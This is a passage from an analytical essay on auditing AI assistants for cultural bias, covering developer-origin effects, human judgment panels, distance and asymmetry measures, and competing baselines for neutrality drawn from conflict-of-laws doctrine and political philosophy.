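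In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) came closer to isolating the developer's contribution by comparing base models with the chat models that seven developers made from them. In one scenario, a military plane from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model must say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. They also ran the scenario with the countries' roles swapped.

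The clearest result came from Qwen 2.5. In English, its base model was close to neutral on China, with log odds of −0.15, while the chat model favored China with log odds of +2.91, or about 18 to 1. The base model had already learned from a large amount of Chinese text, so that text alone doesn't explain the preference, much of which evidently came from Alibaba's later training.

Across all seven developers, the evidence is weaker. Six of the seven chat models moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associated with the maker's country or region, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. A test that also used the sizes of the changes gave p = .032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Baichuan's chat model was close to neutral, and Yi, also from a Chinese company, moved slightly against China.

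Bladon and Bent also counted a move against China as the expected direction for American and French developers. Such a move could reflect a general wariness of China, so it doesn't show that the model came to favor its developer's country. Mistral's French-built chat model disfavored France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favored it only in French (+0.45). The English figure is uncertain because the model put just 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

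An origin effect has less support in everyday culture. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about activities such as eating dinner, then identified the dishes, books, music and other items mentioned. The paper's introduction reports that models align more with their regions of origin, but its main results do not compare models by developer's country. The items are also poor evidence about norms, since a model can mention dumplings and still give American advice about contradicting a boss.

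Zhao and colleagues' pilot tests are more suggestive. Qwen tended to reply in Chinese, its developer's language, whatever the language of the prompt, in up to 80% of responses. Mistral often replied in English, the dominant language rather than its developer's. The researchers added an instruction to reply in the right language, which was sensible for their purposes. An auditor testing whether models default to their developer's norms should record such behavior before correcting it.

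### A preference for Japan

Some defaults favor neither the developer's country nor the United States. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, in 24 languages. Every prompt told the model to choose which place to answer about.

The models usually chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. When they chose somewhere else, five of the eight named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and one named the two equally often. Qwen referred to China 434 times outside Chinese-language prompts and to Japan 1,861 times outside Japanese-language prompts. DeepSeek also named Japan more than three times as often as China.

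No Japanese company built any of these models, so a default to the developer's culture can't be the reason. A default to the dominant culture doesn't fit well either, because English is far more common than Japanese in training text. Models may choose Japan to illustrate a custom because writing about culture often uses it as an example. But choosing Japan as an example is very different from applying Japanese manners to an office in Chicago.

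Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for when in training the preference begins, using English prompts only. Base models from American, French and Chinese developers spread their references fairly evenly among countries, while the instruction-tuned versions concentrated theirs on the United States and Japan. For the OLMo models, the researchers could also test versions from an intermediate stage called supervised fine-tuning, where the concentration first became clear.

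This result limits what an auditor can infer from Qwen's change of heart about China. Developers on three continents carried out the later training, and their models moved toward the same two countries. A default that appears during a developer's own training can therefore come from something many developers share, such as similar example data. (The rise in American bias during tuning in LocQA has the same ambiguity.)

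Results also depend heavily on the topic. Models in the Qwen family answered like Americans about divorce, favored China in military disputes, and named Japan when asked for an example of family life. These were different versions of Qwen, but averaging such topics into one origin contrast would produce a number that didn't reflect the results on any of them.

### Shared data, copied answers and different laws

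A small origin contrast doesn't rule out a home default in the American systems. Companies can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with GPT models. Suppose a US-built assistant applies Chicago manners 71% of the time, solely because its developers are American. A Chinese company that trains on its answers might get a system that does so 68% of the time. The contrast would be three points, and the auditor would wrongly attribute an American home default to the dominant culture.

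Developers also copy each other's methods. Many train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on harmlessness brings models closer to Americans, who rated care for others higher than Chinese respondents did. A Chinese developer could adopt harmlessness as a goal for technical reasons and so give its model some American priorities.

A large contrast is ambiguous for other reasons. China has required models to embody socialist values since 2023, so a Chinese model's harsh portrait of a Hong Kong activist may result from compliance with the law and be weak evidence of the engineers' norms. Buyl and colleagues say a model's region can affect its answers through local law, the choice of training data and the languages the model supports, and that these influences are hard to separate. Cases like the client call reduce this problem, because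 governments are unlikely to regulate advice on correcting a delivery date.

Governments can also influence models built abroad. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that government control of the media already affects models' outputs through their training data. If US-built and China-built models both learn from Chinese state media, they will differ less on the subjects it covers. If the China-built models learn from more of it, the two groups will differ more, even if neither developer made a decision about those subjects.

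An experiment could remove most of these complications. Researchers would recruit teams in Chicago and Hangzhou to write sample answers to the same questions, under the same instructions, then train a separate copy of one base model on each team's answers. The copies would share their original training data, and no law or commercial rival would have influenced one more than the other. If the Chicago copy applied Chicago manners more often than the Hangzhou copy, the sample answers would be the cause. The researchers would need several teams in each city, since two teams in Chicago might differ as much as Gemini and Grok do.

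## Comparing selections with judgments from the communities concerned

An origin contrast can show that an American assistant favors Chicago manners more than a Chinese assistant does, but all the answers come from AI systems. To learn what the people on the client call would want, an auditor has to ask people in Chicago and Lagos, and the result depends heavily on the question.

### Three questions for one accountant

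Suppose the auditor interviews an accountant in Lagos and can ask one of these questions:

- **Belief:** Would greater respect for authority be a good thing?
- **Rating:** Which of these two answers to the junior employee is better?
- **Selection judgment:** The junior works in Chicago, while the senior colleague, the clients and the account are in Lagos. Whose office manners should the junior follow?

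People's judgments about which norms should apply in a situation are the right comparison for the model's choice, because only they measure norm selection directly. These judgments can differ from people's own beliefs. An accountant who values authority may still think that a call with Chicago clients should follow Chicago manners, and a blunt Chicagoan may think that people should be discreet when the clients are in Lagos. Ratings can also mislead, since the accountant may prefer the answer that says to speak up simply because it is shorter or kinder.

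The large datasets that auditors usually use contain beliefs and ratings rather than judgments about whose norms should apply. Immigration polls come closer when they ask whether newcomers should adopt local customs, but settling in a country is different from joining a call. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, reports in *Democracy and AI* that about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives deliberated on what makes an AI system politically biased, and that over 70% agreed across the groups. Those groups were judging a shared standard, as two office panels would, but they weren't deciding whose norms should apply in a particular case. Smaller studies, perhaps of expatriate managers, may contain selection judgments that an auditor could reuse. For a new set of cases, the auditor will probably have to collect new judgments.

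### What surveys of beliefs can supply

Surveys of beliefs are still useful for checking that two communities' norms differ, which an audit has to establish before it can test anything. But the survey questions need sorting first, as the mismatched ones in Jeripity Venkata's audit show. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built training data for AI models from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Of 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 about what people ought to do and dropped the rest, which concerned perceptions (such as whether elections are fair) or personal habits (such as attending religious services).

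Old surveys are another risk. Agarwal and colleagues graded their models against scores from GLOBE, a study of over 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, published in 2004. Managers are a good match for questions about office manners, but many of them have since retired, and a model that correctly describes today's offices could lose points. An auditor who relies on an old survey can build an outdated stereotype into the standard, like the stereotype Jeripity Venkata blamed for the models' advice to users from Japan.

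The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) provides newer data through its Global Dialogues. According to the project's *Global Dialogues* page, CIP recruits people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes discussing questions on Remesh, a platform for large group conversations. The latest round listed in *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), the seventh, had 1,022 participants in 65 countries.

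The questions are mostly about AI itself. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that, across the seven rounds, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that build them. The sixth round was about AI agents that act for a user. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes matters, even if it works more slowly. This gives some support to assistants that ask before assuming a location, although the participants were thinking of money and medical care, not manners. Trust also varied by region. Participants in Asia had more confidence in AI companies than in their governments, while Europeans tended to have more confidence in their governments.

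CIP's summaries need checking against the data, because they give both 38% and 58% as the share of people who think AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives.

CIP calls its sample representative of the globe, but Hadfield, who works there, and Konya reached a less flattering conclusion. They score a sample by how closely its mix of people matches the world's population:

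representativeness = 1 − ½ × (sum over all groups of |share of sample − share of population|)

If a population splits evenly into two groups and the sample splits 80 to 20, the score is 0.7. When Hadfield and Konya grouped people by country, gender and age, the seventh round scored 0.33. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79, because it can't include someone from each of the thousands of groups.

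Researchers can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the estimates less precise. After such weighting, the seventh round was as informative as a random sample of 188 people. The online method also misses rural people. When the weights corrected for country and for urban or rural residence, an average round was equivalent to a random sample of only 96. The World Values Survey covers fewer countries, so it scores lower on representativeness, but its much larger samples are equivalent to a random sample of nearly 5,700 people per wave.

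How much this matters depends on the case. An online sample may suit the client call fairly well, since the call concerns the manners of urban office workers with internet access, but it would be a very poor fit for an inheritance dispute in a farming village. A bigger problem for the client call is that 1,022 people in 65 countries is an average of 16 per country, far too few to draw any conclusions about Lagos.

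### Ratings from PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to collect ratings of AI answers from people in many countries. In conversations that often touched on values, 1,500 people from 75 countries chose between responses from 21 models. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 40% of the participants were from the United States or the United Kingdom and more than 65% were white. About 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English. Each prompt also had only one rater, so PRISM can't show whether a second person from the same country would have agreed.

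In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the range of answers on offer was also a problem. In a study for Meta, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts, 60 in all, covered everyday topics like travel and writing. For each prompt they saw, participants chose among four answers: a model's default, a balanced answer, and two that expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning.

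People's choices varied widely in every country. Most scores were near the middle, but each country had substantial groups favoring every combination of the values tested, which a national average would have hidden. By contrast, the 21 models that answered the same prompts in English almost always leaned toward secular reasoning and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When they told the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

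People can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues trained models on PRISM's original responses, using an AI judge to pick the more traditional answer, and the models barely changed. When the researchers replaced the responses with more varied ones, the same training methods worked. An auditor could make the same mistake by showing a Lagos panel four AI answers to the junior employee that all recommend speaking up. Whichever answer the panel preferred would then follow Chicago norms, even if its members disagreed with them.

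Meta used the more varied responses to build its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's explanation of their choice. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement within a country. The dataset includes no participants from African countries, and a preference for one answer doesn't establish whose norms should govern a shared case.

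Asking raters which answer is typical of their country, rather than which they prefer, can remove some of their personal taste. Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. This makes sense when a sample is too small to be representative, because people can describe a custom they don't follow. But an Indian rater who identifies the typically Indian answer hasn't said which manners should apply on a call between Mumbai and São Paulo. The researchers also wanted raters in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific had too few participants there.

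### Recruiting two panels

The auditor recruits one panel in each city to collect selection judgments. If online services have too few people in Lagos, the auditor has to pay a local research firm to recruit the panel there.

The auditor also has to decide who belongs on each panel. For office manners, working in the city seems a better test than nationality, so a Nigerian-born engineer in Chicago would join the Chicago panel. People who have worked in both cities may understand the conflict best, so the auditor can report their judgments separately. Lagos attracts people from all over Nigeria, and a family firm there may have little in common with a multinational bank. A sample from one employer or one ethnic group would miss this variety.

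The panelists' rank is especially important. A custom that treats contradicting a senior colleague in public as an insult mainly protects senior colleagues, so a panel of managers might defend it more strongly than a panel of juniors. No panel can speak for all of Lagos, but the auditor can publish who was on it and how the answers differed by rank, age, gender and background.

Both panels judge the same mirrored pairs. Each member sees only one version of each pair, chosen at random, because someone who sees both may try to make their answers consistent. People from both cities should check the description of each norm beforehand. Without seeing any AI answers, members then choose Chicago manners, Lagos manners, a compromise or no preference, and give a reason. The auditor keeps every individual verdict, since a 51% majority would support a different conclusion from a 95% majority.

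### Measuring the distance

In one version of the client call, the junior works in Chicago, and everyone else and the account are in Lagos. Suppose 80% of the Lagos panel and 55% of the Chicago panel say Lagos manners should govern, while the model applies them in 30% of its answers. For simplicity, assume nobody chooses a compromise.

distance = |share of the model's answers applying Lagos manners − share of the panel choosing them|

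The model is 50 percentage points from the Lagos panel and 25 from the Chicago panel. Most of the Chicago panel also wanted Lagos manners, so the model favors Chicago manners more than that panel does. No model could match both panels. Choosing Lagos manners between 55% and 80% of the time would give the lowest possible total distance, 25 points, compared with this model's 75.

The distances mean more beside a measure of how far each panel agrees with itself. Two members picked at random agree if both choose Lagos manners or both choose Chicago manners:

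- Lagos panel: 0.80² + 0.20² = 68%
- Chicago panel: 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

The same calculation gives the chance that one of the model's answers agrees with a random panel member:

- Lagos panel: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38%
- Chicago panel: 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 48%

The model thus agrees with people in Chicago almost as often as they agree with each other. In Lagos, its agreement with people is 30 points lower than their agreement with each other. A 25-point gap is a less serious failing when the panel is divided, because any advice would have displeased about half the members.

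The auditor should also split each panel at random and compare the halves. With 100 members per panel, the halves would typically differ by chance by about 6 points in Lagos and 8 in Chicago. If a model differed from a panel by 5 points, the auditor could not tell it apart from the other half of the same panel.

When there are many cases, the auditor calculates the distance for each one before averaging, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. The auditor also reports the direction of each error. In *Prompt and Prejudice*, Rajesh (2026) compared eight models with survey benchmarks for eight countries. Naming a country often brought a model closer to the benchmark, but a smaller distance didn't always mean that the model had moved in the right direction.

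The distance measure rests on the debatable assumption that a model should reproduce a panel's disagreements. A model that always applied Lagos manners would agree with the majority of both panels, yet it would be 20 points from one and 45 from the other. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues for evaluations of this kind, which capture distributions instead of single verdicts. But the junior employee gets only one piece of advice, and may not benefit from 20% of users getting the opposite. The auditor can also report how often the model's most common choice matches the panel's majority. In this example, the audited model's most common choice matches neither panel's majority.

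### Why the mirrored case is needed

The mirrored version puts the junior in Lagos and everyone else, along with the account, in Chicago. It may show that a model doesn't default to its developer's norms, even if the model seems to because it applies Lagos manners only 30% of the time. The table adds invented results for the mirrored version and for a second model.

| | Chooses Lagos manners when most facts point to Lagos | Chooses Chicago manners when most facts point to Chicago | Asymmetry (points) |
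|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos panel | 80% | 65% | −15 |
| Chicago panel | 55% | 85% | 30 |
| Model A | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The models have identical results in the first version, so neither is closer than the other to either panel's judgments. In the mirrored version, Model B applies Chicago manners 30% of the time. In both versions, it follows the manners of the junior's own office in 70% of its answers. The panels think this gives the user's location too much weight, but it is not a preference for Chicago. Model A favors Chicago manners in both versions, which could be due to its developer's culture, the dominant culture or a general preference for frankness.

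The panels also favor their own cities, Chicago's by 30 points and Lagos's by 15. Averaging their judgments would hide this without removing it, and whether the communities' judgments should define neutrality is a separate question. But Model A's asymmetry is twice the Chicago panel's, so it can't be defended as what people in Chicago would want.

### Robots that choose whom to help first

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) compared models with human moral judgments country by country. A language model played a robot deciding which of two sides to help first. The scenarios, set in care, education and public services, pitted a larger group against a smaller one, a younger person against an older one, or a person of higher status against one of lower status.

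The human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. About 2.3 million people made about 40 million decisions. Ng and Kasneci used scores for how strongly people in each country held a preference, from 0 for the weakest of 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. Japan scored 0.00 for sparing the larger group and the United States scored 0.68. People in Japan still preferred to spare more lives, but less strongly than people in any of the other countries.

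Ng and Kasneci tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all well behind today's models, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They collected 57,600 decisions, using nine scenarios, four prompt styles and 100 repetitions. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the model chose an option more often in the language of the country where people preferred it more strongly. On a scale from −1 (every pair reversed) to +1 (every pair in the right order), the overall result was +0.086. Mistral scored highest, at +0.315.

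They also sorted the 576 results into seven types. Each result covers one model's 100 answers to one scenario, in one country and one style of prompt. "Right order" means that, in comparisons with the other three countries, the country fits the human ranking more often than it contradicts it.

| Type | Order of countries | Option favored | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Right | Same as people, with varied answers | 8.3% |
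| Rigid tracking | Right | Same as people, nearly every time | 16.3% |
| Overshoot | Right | Opposite | 15.5% |
| Gradient erased | No net match or mismatch | Usually the same as people | 28.3% |
| Gradient inverted | Wrong | Same as people | 19.6% |
| Non-tracking contradiction | Not right | Opposite, with varied answers | 5.7% |
| Non-tracking rigidity | Not right | Opposite, nearly every time | 6.2% |

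The most common failure was failing to reflect differences between countries, which occurred in 83% of GPT-4o's results on larger and smaller groups. Yet a model that always helps the larger group agrees with the majority in all four countries. Ng and Kasneci count this as a failure because the strength of the model's preference doesn't vary between countries. Their reasoning rests on the same assumption as the distance measure.

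Ng and Kasneci report that the models did nearly twice as well in the Western languages. Calibrated and rigid tracking made up about 31% of results in English and 32% in Spanish, but only 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese. Much of that gap comes from excluding overshoots. A model that correctly gives a weaker preference to Japan can easily fall below 50% and be counted as an overshoot. Counting every result with the right order gives 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese. Some of the tracking in English and Spanish also came from models that nearly always chose the same option, which happened to be one the country strongly preferred.

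The options were also always in the same order, with the larger group, the younger person and the higher-status person as option A. To check whether this mattered, Ng and Kasneci subtracted the same amount from every result and found that the ranking of countries hardly changed. But subtracting a constant can't change a ranking except at the bottom of the scale. If a model prefers option A more strongly in Spanish than in Japanese, this check would not detect it.

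Adding a sentence about the country to the prompt didn't help, but adding examples of local tendencies and an instruction to reason step by step raised the overall score from +0.051 to +0.319. The examples reflected the same Moral Machine scores that Ng and Kasneci used for grading, so part of the gain may come from having told the model the answer.

The Moral Machine data date from 2016 and 2017 and concern fatal crashes, while the robots decide who gets a tutor or a therapy session first. The scenarios also don't involve norm selection, because each takes place in one country with one set of preferences. An auditor could test norm selection by writing a scenario in which Mexican and Japanese guests stay at the same Tokyo hotel, then asking people from both countries whose priorities the robot should follow.

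In one scenario, a CEO and a homeless patient both need a rehabilitation session, and whoever waits risks losing mobility. In the Moral Machine data, people in all four countries lean toward sparing those of higher status, most strongly in Mexico. A robot that matched these preferences exactly would put the CEO first more often in Mexico than in Japan. Ng and Kasneci treat the scores as a description of what people prefer, not as a recommendation, and note that rights and anti-discrimination law may require something else.

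Office panels can produce the same conflict. Suppose the senior colleague makes a sexual remark about the junior during the call, and most of a panel says she should let it pass. If a model advised her to report it, an auditor who scored its distance from the panel as cultural bias would penalize it for protecting her. The auditor should mark such cases before collecting verdicts and leave them out of the average distance. The auditor should also report the answers of junior women on both panels separately, because a majority vote can easily hide them.

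## Deciding what an unbiased result would be

An auditor who leaves out a case because one community's norm is harmful has made a moral judgment. Choosing a baseline also requires a moral judgment, and the choice can determine whether a system looks biased.

In a hypothetical audit of an assistant built in the United States, the auditor collects 200 real questions about dealings between an American office and a Nigerian one, and records which country's norms each answer applies. For simplicity, no answer is a compromise between the two. The assistant applies US norms in 116 cases, or 58%.

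### Six baselines for one result

The clients are in the United States in 124 of the cases (62%) and in Nigeria in the other 76. Panels in both countries also judged every case. If each panel counts equally, 45% of the verdicts favor US norms.

| Baseline | Moral assumption | Expected result | What 58% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | Location makes no moral difference | Advice never changes with the place | The share can't show this |
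| Equal share | Every culture has the same claim | 50% US norms | 8 points too many |
| Share by population | Every person has the same claim | 59% US norms | 1 point too few |
| Stated selection rule (follow the clients' manners) | The facts in the rule are the ones that matter | 62% US norms | 4 points too few |
| Community verdicts | People who live with the norms should decide | 45% US norms | 13 points too many |
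| Equal treatment in mirrored pairs | Communities in the same position deserve the same treatment | Asymmetry of zero | The share can't show this |

The same 116 answers are biased toward the United States on two of these baselines and slightly biased against it on two others.

Requiring the same answer everywhere makes sense when the place is irrelevant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this uniform neutrality and gives the example of a system that should explain where to register to vote whether the user's state is liberal or conservative. But an assistant that applied Chicago office manners everywhere would also pass this test, so in this kind of audit the standard is useful mainly for control cases.

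Arora and colleagues used an equal share for each culture as the standard for DiSCo, and Mor-Lan and colleagues gave equal weight to every country that shares a language in LocQA's expected frequency. An equal share protects small cultures, but it ignores the facts of a case, and the result depends on how the auditor divides the world. DiSCo's 12 cultures include both Indonesia and West Java, an Indonesian province. Under this standard, an unbiased model would give Indonesians two twelfths of its choices and the Chinese, who are about five times as numerous, one twelfth.

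A share by population avoids the problem of dividing up cultures only if everyone agrees on which population to count. The United States has about 340 million people and Nigeria about 240 million, which gives the US share of 59% in the table. Counting only Chicago, with about 2.7 million people, and Lagos, with perhaps 16 million, would lower it to 14%. This baseline also gives small countries little weight. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so the system would be expected to choose Icelandic manners over American ones in about one in 850 cases, even if most of the calls were about Icelandic clients.

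A stated selection rule accounts for the facts, as Whytock's predicted rates for courts did, but the rule itself can be slanted. Suppose the auditor replaced "follow the clients" with "follow the office that runs the account," and American offices ran 75% of the accounts. The new rule would make 58% look like a strong bias against the United States, even though it mentions no country.

Using community verdicts as the baseline requires deciding how much weight each community gets, and weighting them equally is also a moral choice. If the American panel chose US norms in 55% of cases and the Nigerian panel in 35%, the assistant's rate of 58% is 3 points above the first and 23 above the second.

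### Equal results and equal treatment

Political philosophers similarly disagree about whether a state can be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes a policy's intentions, its effects, and how it treats each side. Patten imagines a public field that any group can book for any team sport. Many people want to play softball and only a few want to play cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game. The policy has unequal effects, but it treats both groups equally.

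Equal shares are a standard for a system's effects, while mirrored pairs test how it treats each country. A rule that applies the norms of each client's country treats both countries alike but still uses US norms in 62% of the cases, because more of the clients are in the United States. Patten favors equal treatment partly because almost no policy has equal effects. Intentions are also a poor test. A state that establishes one church only to strengthen its own authority still favors that church, even if it doesn't judge the religion to be true. Likewise, a developer could favor American manners because they are the cheapest to test, without believing they are better.

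An overall share can hide unequal treatment. These two invented systems both apply US norms in 58% of the cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the US: applies US norms | 103 of 124 (83%) | 87 of 124 (70%) |
| Clients in Nigeria: applies Nigerian norms | 63 of 76 (83%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |
| Applies US norms overall | 116 of 200 (58%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Asymmetry | 0 points | 8 points |

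System A departs from the rule at the same rate in both directions. Its overall share is below 62% only because there are more American cases for it to get wrong. System B favors US norms, even though its overall share is also 4 points below the prediction.

Adding the mirrored version of every case removes this problem. The clients are then in each country equally often, so any rule that treats the two countries alike predicts 50%, whether it follows the clients, the account or the senior colleague. If the systems behave the same way in the new versions, the result is:

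share of US norms = 50% + ½ × asymmetry

System A would score 50% and System B 54%. In a fully mirrored set, the auditor should expect an unbiased system to give each side an equal share because of how they built the cases. They don't need to assume that every culture deserves half of all decisions.

### When home norms may be justified

System B's preference might be defensible. Some legal scholars see forum law as the natural starting point for a court. In *The Lex Fori*, Ehrenzweig (1960) called it the basic rule in the conflict of laws, the field that includes choice of law. In *Theory Wars in the Conflict of Laws*, Weinberg (2005) considers a return to forum law for intractable cases and argues that neutrality is a false value in some of the disputes where others defend it.

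This view has limits. Weinberg recounts that in *Home Insurance Co. v. Dick* (1930), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot constitutionally apply its law to a case with which it has no relevant connection. Always deferring to the other side is no better. In a 1935 case, Justice Stone called it "absurd" to read the Constitution as making each state apply the other's law and never its own. An assistant that always chose the foreign office's manners would have an asymmetry of −100 points, as lopsided as always choosing Chicago's.

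At least four reasons could justify some preference for the developer's norms. An auditor can test each one by working out what else would be true if it were the real reason, then checking for that.

**The system knows its home norms better.** A bad guess about Lagos could do more damage than ordinary American tact. English courts have a related problem when they lack evidence of foreign law. In the UK Supreme Court's *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC v Lady Brownlie* (2021), a widow sued in England over a car crash in Egypt that killed her husband, and both sides accepted that Egyptian law governed her claims. The judges distinguished two rules:

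- Under the default rule, English law applies in its own right because neither side has relied on foreign law.
- Under the presumption of similarity, a court can assume that foreign law resembles English law, but only where it is reasonable to expect this.

Because Lady Brownlie had relied on Egyptian law, the court could not apply English law by default. It could presume that Egyptian law was similar enough to make her claims arguable at that early stage. *Inference of Similarity* takes a stricter position, that courts can sometimes reliably infer that foreign law is similar but can never justify a true presumption of similarity.

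A user who mentions Lagos has raised another community's norms, which is something like what Lady Brownlie did. The assistant can no longer answer as if nobody had raised them, although it may infer that some of them are similar. That inference is reasonable for advice to thank the clients at the end of the call, but much less so for advice about contradicting a senior colleague, since offices are well known to differ on this.

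To test whether ignorance of Lagos customs explains the asymmetry, the auditor can separately ask the system what people in Lagos offices expect and compare its answer with the Lagos panel's. The auditor can then repeat the mirrored pairs with both customs stated in the prompt. If an asymmetry of 30 points falls to 4, ignorance probably explains most of it. If it falls only to 25, the system is favoring Chicago for some other reason. The auditor can also compare Chicago with London. If the system knows both cities' manners equally well, ignorance can't explain a preference for Chicago.

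**Users may have agreed to the developer's norms.** In *Comments on the Roundtable Discussion of Choice of Law*, Weintraub thinks forum law should apply unless someone shows that another law is different and relevant. Weintraub prefers the justification given by an earlier judge, who wrote that the parties "acquiesce in the application of the law of the forum."

Litigants usually have lawyers who could have raised foreign law, but the junior employee may not realize that the assistant has chosen a particular office's manners. The senior colleague and the clients haven't agreed to anything either. The argument is stronger when a Chicago company instructs its staff's assistant to follow the company's own manners. The auditor can test the system with that instruction and then with the same one from a Lagos company. If it follows the Chicago company's instruction in 95% of cases and the Lagos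 company's in 70%, its preference for Chicago doesn't come from respect for agreements.

An American developer has to obey American law even when the user is in Lagos. This could explain why its assistant refuses some requests, but hardly why it recommends correcting a colleague aloud. The developer should be able to name the law that requires the preference. If the asymmetry is just as large for questions about gifts and greetings, which the law doesn't regulate, the law doesn't explain it.

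**Some protections should hold everywhere.** Fisher and colleagues based 48 questions on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged that a model should answer them directly, without balancing opposing views. GPT-4o did so for 64.6% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints for 68.8%, which counted against it here but would have counted in its favor on a standard that requires a range of views. (Both models are long out of date.)

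A universal protection applies equally to the developer's own community. Suppose a manager pressures a junior employee to hide a safety defect. If the assistant objects in 95% of cases when the manager is in Lagos but only 60% when the manager is in Chicago, it is holding Lagos to a stricter standard.

A call between Lagos and Jakarta tests several of these reasons at once. Nobody on the call is American, and no American company set up the assistant. If the assistant still recommends American manners, which the codebook records as "other," the only link to the United States is the developer. Ignorance or a basic protection might excuse that recommendation, but the users' agreement would not, and American law is unlikely to.

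### When nobody raises another norm

The default rule matters because most users never mention that another community's norms might apply. In *Interest Analysis and the Presumption of Forum Law*, Kramer examines the American scholar Brainerd Currie's argument that courts should start from forum law and depart from it only for a good reason.

Currie used *Walton v. Arabian American Oil Co.* as an example. A man from Arkansas was injured in Saudi Arabia and sued a Delaware company in New York. He did not establish what Saudi law was, so the court dismissed his claim. Currie would have let him recover under New York law unless the company showed that Saudi Arabia had an interest in the case. He considered this the "normal and natural" practice. He thought dismissal was harsh, and that a New York court looking for a just rule should turn to the law that had served New York's own people.

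Kramer replies that dismissing the claim was a decision on its merits, because the plaintiff never showed that any law entitled him to win. Courts already require plaintiffs to show this in purely domestic cases, so they need no presumption in favor of forum law. Kramer is "astonished" that anyone could find it natural to use New York law to settle a claim over an accident in Saudi Arabia between people from Arkansas and Delaware.

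Currie's argument is more persuasive for an assistant than for a court in one respect. The junior has about ten seconds and no claim to prove, so refusing to advise would be useless. But an assistant has less excuse than a court for applying home norms silently. The New York court had to apply some law or dismiss the case, while an assistant can also give advice and state its assumption: "If your office is comfortable with open corrections, speak up now. Otherwise, message your colleague." That takes a few more words and leaves the choice with the junior.

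### The objection that no neutral standpoint exists

The legal realist Walter Wheeler Cook argued that courts always apply their own law and policy, even when they claim to be applying someone else's. As Weinberg explains the argument, a court that departs from local law is still expressing a local policy, since otherwise it would not have departed. By the same reasoning, an American company that trains its assistant to respect Lagos manners is still acting on its own values, which include the belief that people should respect other cultures.

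Fisher and colleagues make a similar objection to political neutrality in AI. They argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. A position halfway between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to help the stronger side. Auditors also can't easily verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Fisher and colleagues add that training data and human feedback introduce biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

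The philosopher Joseph Raz raised a problem that applies directly to audits. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) presents his example of a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay could supply something useful to both armies that only one lacks. Sending supplies would help that side, but if Uruguay sent nothing, that side could complain of being left at a disadvantage. Which course is neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz held that there are always conflicting baselines with no rational grounds for preferring one. The 200 cases seem to illustrate this well.

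Iwasa adds an arithmetic argument in which people want different amounts of something from the state. If one person wants −4 units and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by providing 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa suggests that the state could approximate neutrality by providing an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000.

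But that works only if neutrality means similar ratios. At 1,000, the distances are 1,004, 999 and 994, which are within about 1% of each other. The largest gap between two distances is 10 units, compared with 5 when the state provides 1. So which amount is more neutral depends on whether we compare ratios or gaps, which is Raz's problem again. An assistant that refuses to advise any office resembles the state that provides 1,000, because it treats everyone almost equally by helping none of them.

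Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, but Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to support approximating it. The remark helps an auditor only after someone has chosen a baseline from which to measure departures.

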